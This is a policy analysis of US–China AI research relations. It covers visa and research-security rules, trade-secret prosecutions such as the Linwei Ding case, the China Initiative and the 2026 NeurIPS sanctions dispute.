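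The case for restrictions is stronger for an employee of a weapons laboratory than for someone who studied mathematics at a university that also does military research. Proclamation 10043 applies to both in the same way. A Carnegie Endowment working paper calls such restrictions overly broad and argues that they hurt many skilled Chinese graduate students who have contributed to American science.

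*If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), an opinion article first published by Fox News, goes further and calls for major cuts in the number of Chinese students, on the grounds that universities offer enormous opportunities for espionage. The article responds to Trump's claim that China had stolen American voter files, which China denies. Cutting student numbers might punish China, but it would not protect voter files, and it would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with AI.

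Johnston and Zegart's Hoover Institution study distinguishes the problem of retention from one they call independence, which is that China now trains leading researchers who never go to America. The NeurIPS data support this distinction. By the estimate above, 56 percent of Chinese-educated authors in 2025 had taken all their degrees in China and worked there, so no policy for keeping foreign graduates in America could have kept them.

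But the two problems overlap. A student who won a place at Stanford, failed to get a visa and then joined DeepSeek would look just like someone who never wanted to leave. Some of what Johnston and Zegart call independence may therefore result from American visa policy, and a study of DeepSeek's authors can't show how much.

The government could test whether the ban keeps out more people than the count of refused students suggests, without ending it. Proclamation 10043 already allows the secretaries of state and homeland security to exempt fields that would not help China's military. Much of AI has military uses, so they could not sensibly exempt all of it, but they could start with subjects such as the theory of learning algorithms or medical imaging. If applications from covered universities then rose much faster in those subjects than in others, that would show the ban had been deterring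 people from applying.

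## Research security rules and whom they reach

Visa rules decide which researchers can enter a country. Research security rules limit what researchers in the country may share, keep or accept, and many apply to citizens as well as foreigners. People who argue for research security rules often combine four harms that need different rules.

### Four harms

Trade secret theft means taking valuable information that its owner keeps confidential, such as a chip design. People of any nationality can commit it, and it harms the owner no matter who receives the information. Governments deal with it through criminal law, and companies through their own security.

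Controlled technology can leave a country without being stolen. A company without a licence can break the law by showing restricted source code to an employee who is a foreign citizen. A rule against such sharing has to specify which technologies and countries it covers.

Undisclosed foreign posts or funding mainly harm the organisation that pays for the research. Even if a professor with an American government grant and a secret contract with a university in China has transferred nothing, the agency that awarded the grant can't tell whether China is also paying for the same work or whether someone else has a claim to the results.

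Open research can help a foreign military even when nobody breaks a rule or hides anything. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's AI model Llama for military use. Meta had put the model online for people to download.

| Harm | Main American rules | Whom they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Economic Espionage Act | Everyone |
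| Release of controlled technology | Export controls, including deemed exports | For releases inside the US, foreigners without permanent residence |
| Undisclosed foreign posts or funding | NSPM-33 and the rules of each funding agency | Senior researchers with federal funding, and people who help award it |
| Open research that helps a foreign military | Limits on funding for joint research | Universities and researchers with certain foreign partners |

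No rule can make a published paper secret. A Chinese military laboratory can read a NeurIPS paper by five Americans as easily as one with a co-author in Beijing, so removing the co-author does not protect the published result. A restriction can still protect what the paper leaves out, such as unpublished data and code, failed experiments, and the practical skill people gain by working together. It can also delay access to a result by the months between discovery and publication. Keeping the result from a foreign military would require not publishing it, which would also keep it from everyone else.

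### The exemption for fundamental research

The United States has exempted most open research from security controls since the Cold War. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive known as NSDD-189, covers federally funded work at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unlike work that companies or governments ordinarily keep secret.

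Under the directive, an agency that wants to control such research for national security reasons has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The agency may not restrict unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," so Congress can impose limits that an agency could not impose alone.

NSDD-189 drew on a 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences, which found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open publication had contributed little. That finding may not apply to China, because far more Chinese students than Soviet students have worked in American laboratories. The National Academies have also noted that it became less clear what counts as fundamental research when the government introduced "controlled unclassified information", a category between secret and public.

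Export controls have a similar exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a section of the Commerce Department's export rules, exempts results that researchers intend and are free to publish. Researchers lose the exemption if a sponsor can veto publication. They keep it if the sponsor only checks a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delays publication to apply for a patent. The exemption doesn't cover controlled technology that others give the researchers for the project.

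Most of the research behind NeurIPS papers probably qualifies for the fundamental research exemption, but the unpublished training methods of a company like OpenAI do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the exemption even to joint research with organisations on its Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements, provided the work stays within fundamental research.

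### Deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats a deemed export, the release of technology or source code to a foreigner, as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same material to that country. The rule does not apply to naturalised Americans or permanent residents of the United States, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*.

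ITAR, a separate set of rules for military technology, is stricter. It counts every country where a foreigner holds or has held citizenship, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. The table shows how the two sets of rules treat four employees.

| Employee in the United States | Commercial technology is an export to | Military technology is an export to |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
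| Chinese citizen with a green card | No deemed export | No deemed export |
| Former Chinese citizen, now Canadian | Canada | Canada and China |
| American citizen of Chinese descent | No deemed export | No deemed export |

All four could have first degrees from Tsinghua, so a count of Chinese-educated researchers shows little about how many people the rule covers. The rule does not cover most established researchers, because many have green cards or have become citizens. It affects students and recent graduates most.

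A researcher with a green card who moves to Shanghai still needs a licence to take controlled technology along, because that is an ordinary export. Customs officers can't enforce this rule by inspection when the technology is knowledge the researcher remembers.

### Disclosure rules

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021, during the last week of his first term. It directed the agencies that fund research to collect the same kinds of information from everyone with significant influence over that research.

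Lead researchers and other senior staff on federal grants must disclose their jobs, their other positions (including unpaid and honorary ones), their participation in foreign talent programmes, and all other support for their research. Support includes non-cash help, such as a student paid by a foreign university. Scientists in government laboratories and the officials who run the grants must disclose the same things. Peer reviewers must too, except that they may leave out other support. People who break the rules can lose their grants or become ineligible for federal money, and those who lie may face prosecution.

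NSPM-33 names China as a country that exploits open research, but its disclosure rules do not depend on a researcher's nationality. They cover an American with a part-time post in Wuhan and a Chinese citizen with one in Paris.

These rules do not apply to many AI researchers. Nearly half of the Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still in the United States work for companies. Companies pay for most of their own AI research, so the rules would rarely apply to their staff. The rules also apply to few doctoral students, because students are not usually senior members of a project.

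NSPM-33 also requires institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run security programmes that cover computer security, foreign travel and staff training. West Virginia University's *NSPM-33 Data & Technology Impacts* gives July 2025 as the start date for the agencies' updated policies, or possibly later for some.

### Bills in Congress

The SAFE Research Act would have gone much further than requiring disclosure. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) barred federal research money for anyone who, at the time of application or in the previous five years, had an affiliation with a "hostile foreign entity" or had collaborators with one. Affiliations that ended within 90 days of the law taking effect would not count, and agencies could grant waivers for national security.

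The House passed the act in September 2025 as part of the yearly defence bill. Universities and publishers objected mainly to how much the word "affiliation" covered. STM and AAP (2025), two publishers' associations, warned that the act would treat a joint paper as presumptive evidence of collaboration with a hostile entity. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) cites a study of 8,575 tumours, by the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities, that the act would have barred. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the act, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

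Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill that December. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that they gave a one-year extension to a narrower provision that discourages the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions.

The following year's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would extend that limit again. The text, dated 8 December 2026, would also make the Pentagon's research security programme permanent law. Its part on research contains nothing like the SAFE Research Act's ban across all agencies. In June, the AAU described a Senate version of the programme that would require a chief research security officer at every university with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding. The AAU was also campaigning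 against the DETERRENT Act, which the House passed in March 2025 and which would greatly lower the value at which universities must report foreign gifts and contracts.

In August 2026, without waiting for these bills, the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review their foreign partnerships or risk losing future research funding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). The universities had to check their partners against a list of institutions that the department considers a security concern, and look for any release of export-controlled information. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* names Harvard, MIT and Cornell among the 30. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that some institutions had cut foreign ties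 by October to comply.

### Canada's two lists

Canada has a narrower rule with some of the same aims as the SAFE Research Act. Since May 2024, its federal granting agencies have used a list of sensitive research areas, including AI, and a list of more than 100 foreign organisations with military or security ties, most of them in China. An agency refuses a grant if the project aims to advance a listed area and anyone working on it under the grant currently holds a post at a listed organisation or receives support from one.

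Both conditions have to apply, and citizenship isn't a factor, so a Chinese citizen in Toronto with no such tie can lead an AI project, while a Canadian with a current post at a listed university can't. Unlike Proclamation 10043, the rule doesn't cover past affiliations. Researchers also know in advance which partners would make them ineligible for a grant.

Canada's rule is easy to avoid, however. A researcher can resign from a listed university shortly before applying, and a military can work through an unlisted organisation. The rule also covers only federal grants, so a company or private foundation can still pay for the project.

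### The case for stronger rules

The best-known case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. About three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was recruiting him, he began copying thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. He uploaded them to a personal account, and Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023.

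In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

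Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding's lawyers had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned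 over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case proves that one engineer could take some of the most valuable information in AI, but not that China's government was behind it. People who favour stronger rules reply that whether the government was involved matters little for security, because it could demand the secrets from any Chinese company that had them. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An engineer in California whose parents live in China may also find such a demand hard to refuse.

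The law gives the Chinese state power over its citizens, but it doesn't show how often officials use that power on researchers abroad. It is also no reason to suspect Americans of Chinese descent, who are not Chinese citizens.

Prosecutors have proved a connection to the Chinese state in other cases. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago as an engineering student in 2013 and worked for Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, collecting information on possible recruits. A jury convicted Ji in 2022 of charges including acting as an unregistered Chinese agent, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. Xu received 20 years for trying to steal aircraft engine technology.

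Stolen technology can also have direct military uses. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in the Los Angeles area, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets after transferring more than 3,600 files from his employer, including some about sensors that detect nuclear missile launches. The Justice Department says he was sentenced to 46 months in prison. He is a citizen of both the United States and China, so deemed export rules would not have stopped his employer from showing him the files.

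Some Chinese universities work closely with the armed forces, especially the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group that includes Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. In a 2020 study of where graduates of leading Chinese universities went to work, Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University found that about three quarters of the graduates hired by China's state-owned defence companies came from these seven. An American law now requires an updated list of Chinese universities that do military research, according to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*.

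This is a good reason to examine projects with the Seven Sons closely, but it does not mean that most of their graduates work for the military. Even if a defence company hires mainly from one university, most of that university's graduates may work elsewhere.

Supporters of stronger rules also argue that court cases show only a small part of the problem. A skilled thief leaves little evidence, a company may prefer not to report a theft, and prosecutors may drop a case rather than reveal secrets in court. They are probably right, but their argument provides no estimate of how much higher the actual number of thefts is.

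### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft, and ended it in February 2022. Prosecutors had brought such cases before. BC Law Magazine's *The China Syndrome* (2017) cites 14 cases of Chinese economic espionage that led to convictions between the start of 2013 and April 2016. It also describes failed prosecutions, including that of Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist whom the government accused of sharing a secret device with China. Prosecutors dropped the charges after other scientists explained that his emails described something else.

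Early cases under the initiative concerned companies. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that scientists became frequent targets from 2019. John Hemann, who prosecuted some of the first cases, told Law360 that the pursuit of Chinese scientists was "a shortcut" to solving a difficult policy problem.

The Justice Department never published a full list of China Initiative cases. In December 2021, reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled one with 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned what the reporters called research integrity, mostly failures to disclose foreign ties.

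The conviction rate is low partly because many defendants were hackers or officials in China who will probably never face an American court, and partly because some cases were still open. The outcomes for university scientists are more informative, because most of them were in the United States.

| Scientist | University | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu | Tennessee | Hiding ties to a Chinese university | Mistrial, then acquittal in 2021 |
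| Gang Chen | MIT | Hiding Chinese ties from a funding agency | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2022 |
| Feng Tao | Kansas | Hiding a post in China | Convictions overturned, the last in 2024 |
| Charles Lieber | Harvard | Lying about a Chinese talent programme, and tax offences | Convicted in 2021 and sentenced to house arrest |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample. None of the four scientists was charged with spying or stealing trade secrets. Lieber, the only one whose conviction stood, is not of Chinese descent, so a screen based on origin would have missed him.

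When Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative, he said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of prejudice. But he accepted that grouping these cases under one heading had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department continued to prosecute such cases under other names.

Scientists could also lose their jobs without a trial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asked universities about 246 scientists it suspected of breaking its rules, mostly over ties to China. By early 2023, 103 of them had lost their jobs, Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science*. About four in five of the 246 were Asian. Some had seriously misled the NIH, but the totals don't show how many, because universities rarely explain publicly why a professor left.

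### Effects on scientists and their work

In a 2021 survey of almost 2,000 scientists at 83 American universities, 42 percent of Chinese researchers felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with about 9 percent of those who were not Chinese. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though people who felt strongly about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending. In a 2023 paper, they reported that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them.

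The sample wasn't random, so these percentages may be too high for Chinese-American academics as a whole. Many more researchers also think about leaving than leave, and only 13 of the 100 in Sheehan and Zhuang's study left. The avoidance of federal grants may matter more, because counts of departures don't include professors who stay but give up on a project.

Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on scientific papers to estimate how many scientists of Chinese descent left the United States. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to China rose from 48 to 67 percent. These figures imply that moves to China rose fourfold, from about 430 to 1,760 a year.

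The initiative can't have caused all of the rise in departures, which began before 2018. The number of Chinese scientists in America grew over the same period, Chinese universities were hiring, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years. The method also identifies people by name, so it can mistake two people for one migrant, as happened in the study of DeepSeek's authors.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang have better evidence of a causal effect because they used a comparison group. They followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began in 2018, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the measure of productivity accounted for the impact of their papers. The effect was larger in fields with more American–Chinese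 collaboration. Trade disputes and travel limits could also have affected these scientists. The size of the effect may not apply to AI research, which doesn't depend on NIH money the way medical research does.

The restrictions seem to have affected Chinese research too. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2023 that the China Initiative lowered the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. Losing legal collaboration made scientists in both countries less productive. People who want to slow China's progress might count the decline in Chinese research as a benefit, though the initiative's stated purpose was to stop theft.

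### Purdue's graduate offers

Universities can go further than the law requires. In the winter of 2025–26, staff and students at Purdue University, a large engineering school in Indiana, told reporters that the university was withdrawing or blocking graduate offers to applicants from China and a few other countries, including some applicants whom departments had already chosen. In March 2025, the House committee on China had written to Purdue and five other universities to ask about their Chinese students.

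The reports describe an unwritten policy and rely largely on accounts from people at the university, so the number of applicants affected and the reasons are uncertain. If the reports are accurate, the policy excluded people because of their citizenship, regardless of what they planned to study or where they had worked.

A university has an incentive to be too strict when it screens applicants. It may lose federal money and face questions in Congress if it admits someone who later steals research, whereas rejecting an honest applicant mostly harms the applicant and the research they would have done.

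### Screening for rare offenders

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10 of a country's 10,000 researchers are stealing secrets or breaking the rules in some other serious way. A screening system catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,990, which is about 500 people. The chance that a flagged researcher is an offender is

9 / (9 + 500) = 1.8 percent.

The system catches 90 percent of offenders, but because offenders are so rare, it flags about 55 innocent people for every guilty one. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the system could wrongly flag only nine of the 9,990 innocent researchers, or 0.09 percent.

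The next table compares ways of screening the same 10,000 people. Its numbers are also invented. Eight of the ten offenders are assumed to be of Chinese origin, which favours screening by origin.

| What the screen looks for | People flagged | Offenders caught | Offenders among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin | 3,000 | 8 | 0.3% |
| Access to valuable secrets | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| A current post at a military-linked institution | 100 | 4 | 4% |
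| Copying many confidential files to a private account | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Even with that assumption, screening by origin flags 2,992 innocent people and misses two offenders. Screening by access catches as many offenders while flagging less than a seventh as many people. A company also doesn't have to treat anyone as a suspect, because it can record who opens its most valuable files and apply the same rule to every employee.

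The real numbers are unknown and could be more favourable to screening, because the share of offenders may be much higher in some groups than among researchers as a whole. If one in 20 members of a group were offenders, the first system above would be right about half the time it flagged someone. An offender rate that high might be realistic for people who hide a contract with a military laboratory while holding an American grant, but nobody has shown it to be true of Chinese students in general.

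Investigators can also combine signals. If a second, independent check catches 90 percent of the remaining offenders and clears 95 percent of the innocent, about eight offenders and 25 innocent people stay under suspicion, so roughly one in four is guilty. The improvement is smaller if both checks rely on the same thing, such as frequent travel to China.

Some signals are much more precise than these because few honest employees would produce them. Prosecutors say Ding, for example, had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he were at work. But precise signals often come after someone has already copied the files, whereas employers and funding agencies can check a person's current positions before giving access. Offenders can also learn to avoid the signals that investigators look for.

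The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Raising 500 false alarms to catch nine offenders may be acceptable if a flag leads to a few questions about a grant form, but is much harder to justify if it leads to a criminal charge or a lost job.

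## Joint papers and the 2026 sanctions dispute at NeurIPS

Despite these rules, researchers at American and Chinese institutions still write papers together, though few of these papers appear at NeurIPS. WIRED counted 141 among the 5,290 papers in the main track in 2025, and 134 among 4,497 the year before. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The Economist counted nearly 4,000 papers at the 2025 conference with first authors in one of the two countries, so at most about 4 percent of those were joint work.

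Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that researchers in the United States and China had written more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Britain came a distant second among China's partners. The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that American–Chinese collaboration in AI peaked in 2019.

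Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was a communications chair for NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. That is compatible with WIRED's count, because at a rate of 2.7 percent, someone familiar with 30 NeurIPS papers would expect fewer than one to be joint.

### What joint authorship misses

Much shared work does not appear in author lists. *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that WIRED also found Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models were part of more than 60 papers by American authors. These numbers equal roughly 5 percent of the papers with first authors in China and 3 percent of those with first authors in the United States. For example, a Berkeley student who adapts Qwen for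 a new task builds on years of work by engineers in Hangzhou who are not listed as authors.

This is reuse rather than collaboration, since anyone can download these models without speaking to the people who made them. It can continue when visas, travel limits or fear of investigation keep researchers apart, as long as companies keep releasing models.

Counts of joint papers also miss people who have moved. If a professor who studied at Tsinghua and three doctoral students from Wuhan write a paper at Stanford, it counts as purely American. The counts can also overstate collaboration, since one professor with posts in both countries can produce a "joint" paper alone.

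### From the handbook to the apology

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published an author handbook with a new rule on sanctions. A foundation registered in California runs the conference, and according to the handbook, American law forbids it to provide "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. The handbook counted peer review, editing and publishing as services, so NeurIPS would not accept or publish papers from those institutions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a commentary that reproduces the original text, notes that the rule linked to the general sanctions search tool of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions.

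The China Computer Federation (CCF) responded on 25 March by asking all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organisers promptly corrected the mistake, according to Zhan Yuan's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* ("CAST and the CCF issue statements"), a report for the newspaper Guangming Daily.

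The next day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). Individual researchers were already refusing to take part. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles and that a University of Illinois professor declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, also refused to review and called the policy absurd, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

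On 27 March, CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund trips to NeurIPS 2026 and that scholars applying for its projects could no longer present papers from that conference as representative achievements. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS soon afterwards apologised on X and narrowed the rule.

CAST's second measure was milder than some accounts suggest. It covers only projects that CAST itself funds, although *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* links it to tenure and institutional rankings. CAST also promised to keep recognising the influence of these papers if a Chinese national society had evaluated them. The CCF's threat was probably more serious, because a paper at a class A conference can help an academic win promotion.

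### Which lists the rule covered

OFAC's search tool combines several lists with very different legal effects. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDNs). The government freezes SDNs' assets, and Americans may not do business with them or provide them services. Baptista says this list is often used against militants and drug traffickers.

The tool also lists companies that the Treasury considers part of China's "military-industrial complex", such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Americans may not trade these companies' publicly listed securities, but this restriction does not apply to reviewing their papers.

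OFAC's tool does not search the Commerce Department's Entity List, a separate list that restricts exports and has included Huawei since 2019. However, the handbook's reference to "trade restrictions" could have led readers to think the rule covered that list.

| List | Main legal effect | Barred by the rule of 23 March | Barred by the rule of 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List (Treasury) | Frozen assets, no business or services | Yes | Yes |
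| Military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Americans may not trade their securities | Yes, through the link | No |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports need a licence | Unclear from the wording, but not through the link | No |

The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names Huawei and SMIC among the companies the first version of the rule would have excluded. The Wire China adds SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, which are known for image and face recognition, and reports that the rule appeared to cover the companies' collaborators too. A doctoral student at Tsinghua with a co-author at Huawei could then have lost the chance to publish a paper, so a ban on a few dozen companies might have affected many university authors.

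Some news reports confused the lists. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page places Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC on the SDN List. If that were right, the correction would not have helped them. Tang says about 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN List but also describes the first version of the rule as covering only that list, so the figure may come from the broader search tool.

NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes SDNs and anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" one. NeurIPS accepts papers from institutions in the "Non-SDN" category. The rule does not define "affiliated", so a university that receives money from an SDN can't be sure whether it is excluded.

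### Peer review under American sanctions

The legal duty not to review papers by SDNs is less settled than NeurIPS suggests. In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission before editing papers from countries under embargo. The Transmitter reports that the reversal let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) go on reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. According to Caixin's summary, OFAC could still treat substantial rewriting or co-authorship as a prohibited service.

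That decision concerned authors from embargoed countries. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service when the author is an SDN. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as finished books and articles, but reviewers help improve a paper before it is finished. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service, but only under narrow conditions. A foundation that could face penalties has good reason to be cautious about SDNs, but much less reason to be cautious about Huawei, because no list that includes Huawei forbids Americans to review its papers.

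The IEEE made a similar mistake in 2019, when it stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. The CCF protested much as it did in 2026, and the dispute ended after the department clarified that export rules did not prohibit peer review. OFAC has issued no such clarification about SDNs, so the present NeurIPS rule rests on the foundation's own reading of the law. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have explained in the handbook whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

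### After the apology

According to The Wire China, CAST was still refusing to recognise the papers in April, after NeurIPS had changed the rule. It does not appear to have announced a reversal since.

The CCF seems not to have carried out its threat, which applied only if NeurIPS failed to correct the rule. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's list of CCF-recommended conferences, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, has NeurIPS in class A with its 2026 deadlines, but the list is undated and could be older than the dispute. It is also unclear whether the CCF formally withdrew its call for a boycott.

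Abstracts for NeurIPS 2026 were due on 4 May, so Chinese researchers had about five weeks after the apology to decide whether to submit. One told The Wire China that the choice was difficult, partly because his collaborators worked at different institutions and companies with different priorities. A former area chair said many of his peers would stay away because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. He also said CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their meetings more competitive.

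No count by country appears to exist yet for submissions, accepted papers, reviewers or attendees at NeurIPS 2026. The main meeting runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. Sokolov and Kogan put attendance at about 35,000, compared with the roughly 25,000 that KrASIA reported for 2025.

The number of accepted papers makes a very large boycott unlikely. If 37 percent of the 5,290 main-track papers in 2025 had first authors in China, about 1,960 came from China and 3,330 from everywhere else. The 2026 main track has 7,896 papers. If the number from China had halved, the rest of the world would have had to supply about 6,900, more than twice as many as the year before. Even if the number from China had stayed the same, the number from the rest of the world would have had to grow by 78 percent, whereas the whole main track grew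 by 18 percent between 2024 and 2025. But if one in ten authors in China stayed away, we could not tell from the total.

The official figures for workshops, the smaller specialised meetings held alongside the conference, don't show whether the dispute affected participation either. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports 477 proposals, significantly more than the year before, of which NeurIPS accepted 102. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review the proposals and recruited 353. It doesn't break down the roughly two thirds who did not take part by country, or give a figure for earlier years.

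### Did China's share of papers force the change?

*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that China had leverage because the conference depends on papers and reviewers from China. It puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at 12 to 15 percent. The Economist's count found that 37 percent had first authors in China, so the paper understates how much the conference depends on Chinese papers. Other American organisations depend on Chinese authors too. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), based in New York, told The Wire China that 40 percent of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025 had corresponding authors in China.

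The timing fits this view. NeurIPS had to recruit thousands of reviewers before May, and it apologised within hours of CAST's announcement.

A refusal to review would have hurt the conference most if Chinese researchers had kept submitting papers. Suppose 30 percent of both reviewers and submissions come from China. If only the reviewers leave, each remaining reviewer has 43 percent more papers to review. If the authors leave too, as the CCF wanted, each reviewer's workload stays the same and the conference becomes smaller. A full boycott would also have deprived Chinese academics of publications they need for their careers, which may be why some hesitated to join.

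On the *2026 Conference* page, the NeurIPS organisers instead blame a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and describe the corrected policy as consistent with those of the ACM, the IEEE and past NeurIPS meetings. Baptista also reports that earlier restrictions had applied only to SDNs, although Caixin reported that the conference had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The corrected rule still wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which makes it easier to believe that the original link was a careless mistake.

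NeurIPS's account is also consistent with its withdrawing only the restrictions that the law didn't require and keeping the ban on SDNs. China's share of papers didn't give it a say in running the conference either. The foundation's 2025 board had no members from institutions in mainland China, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*.

The two explanations are compatible. A legal error best explains why NeurIPS could change the rule, and pressure probably explains why it did so in four days. Researchers in Singapore and the United States also objected, so the pressure did not come only from China. Organisations that apply sanctions too broadly often have little reason to check for the mistake, because the people they exclude cannot force them to. Chinese researchers could force NeurIPS to check, but nothing in the episode suggests they could have persuaded it to break American law.
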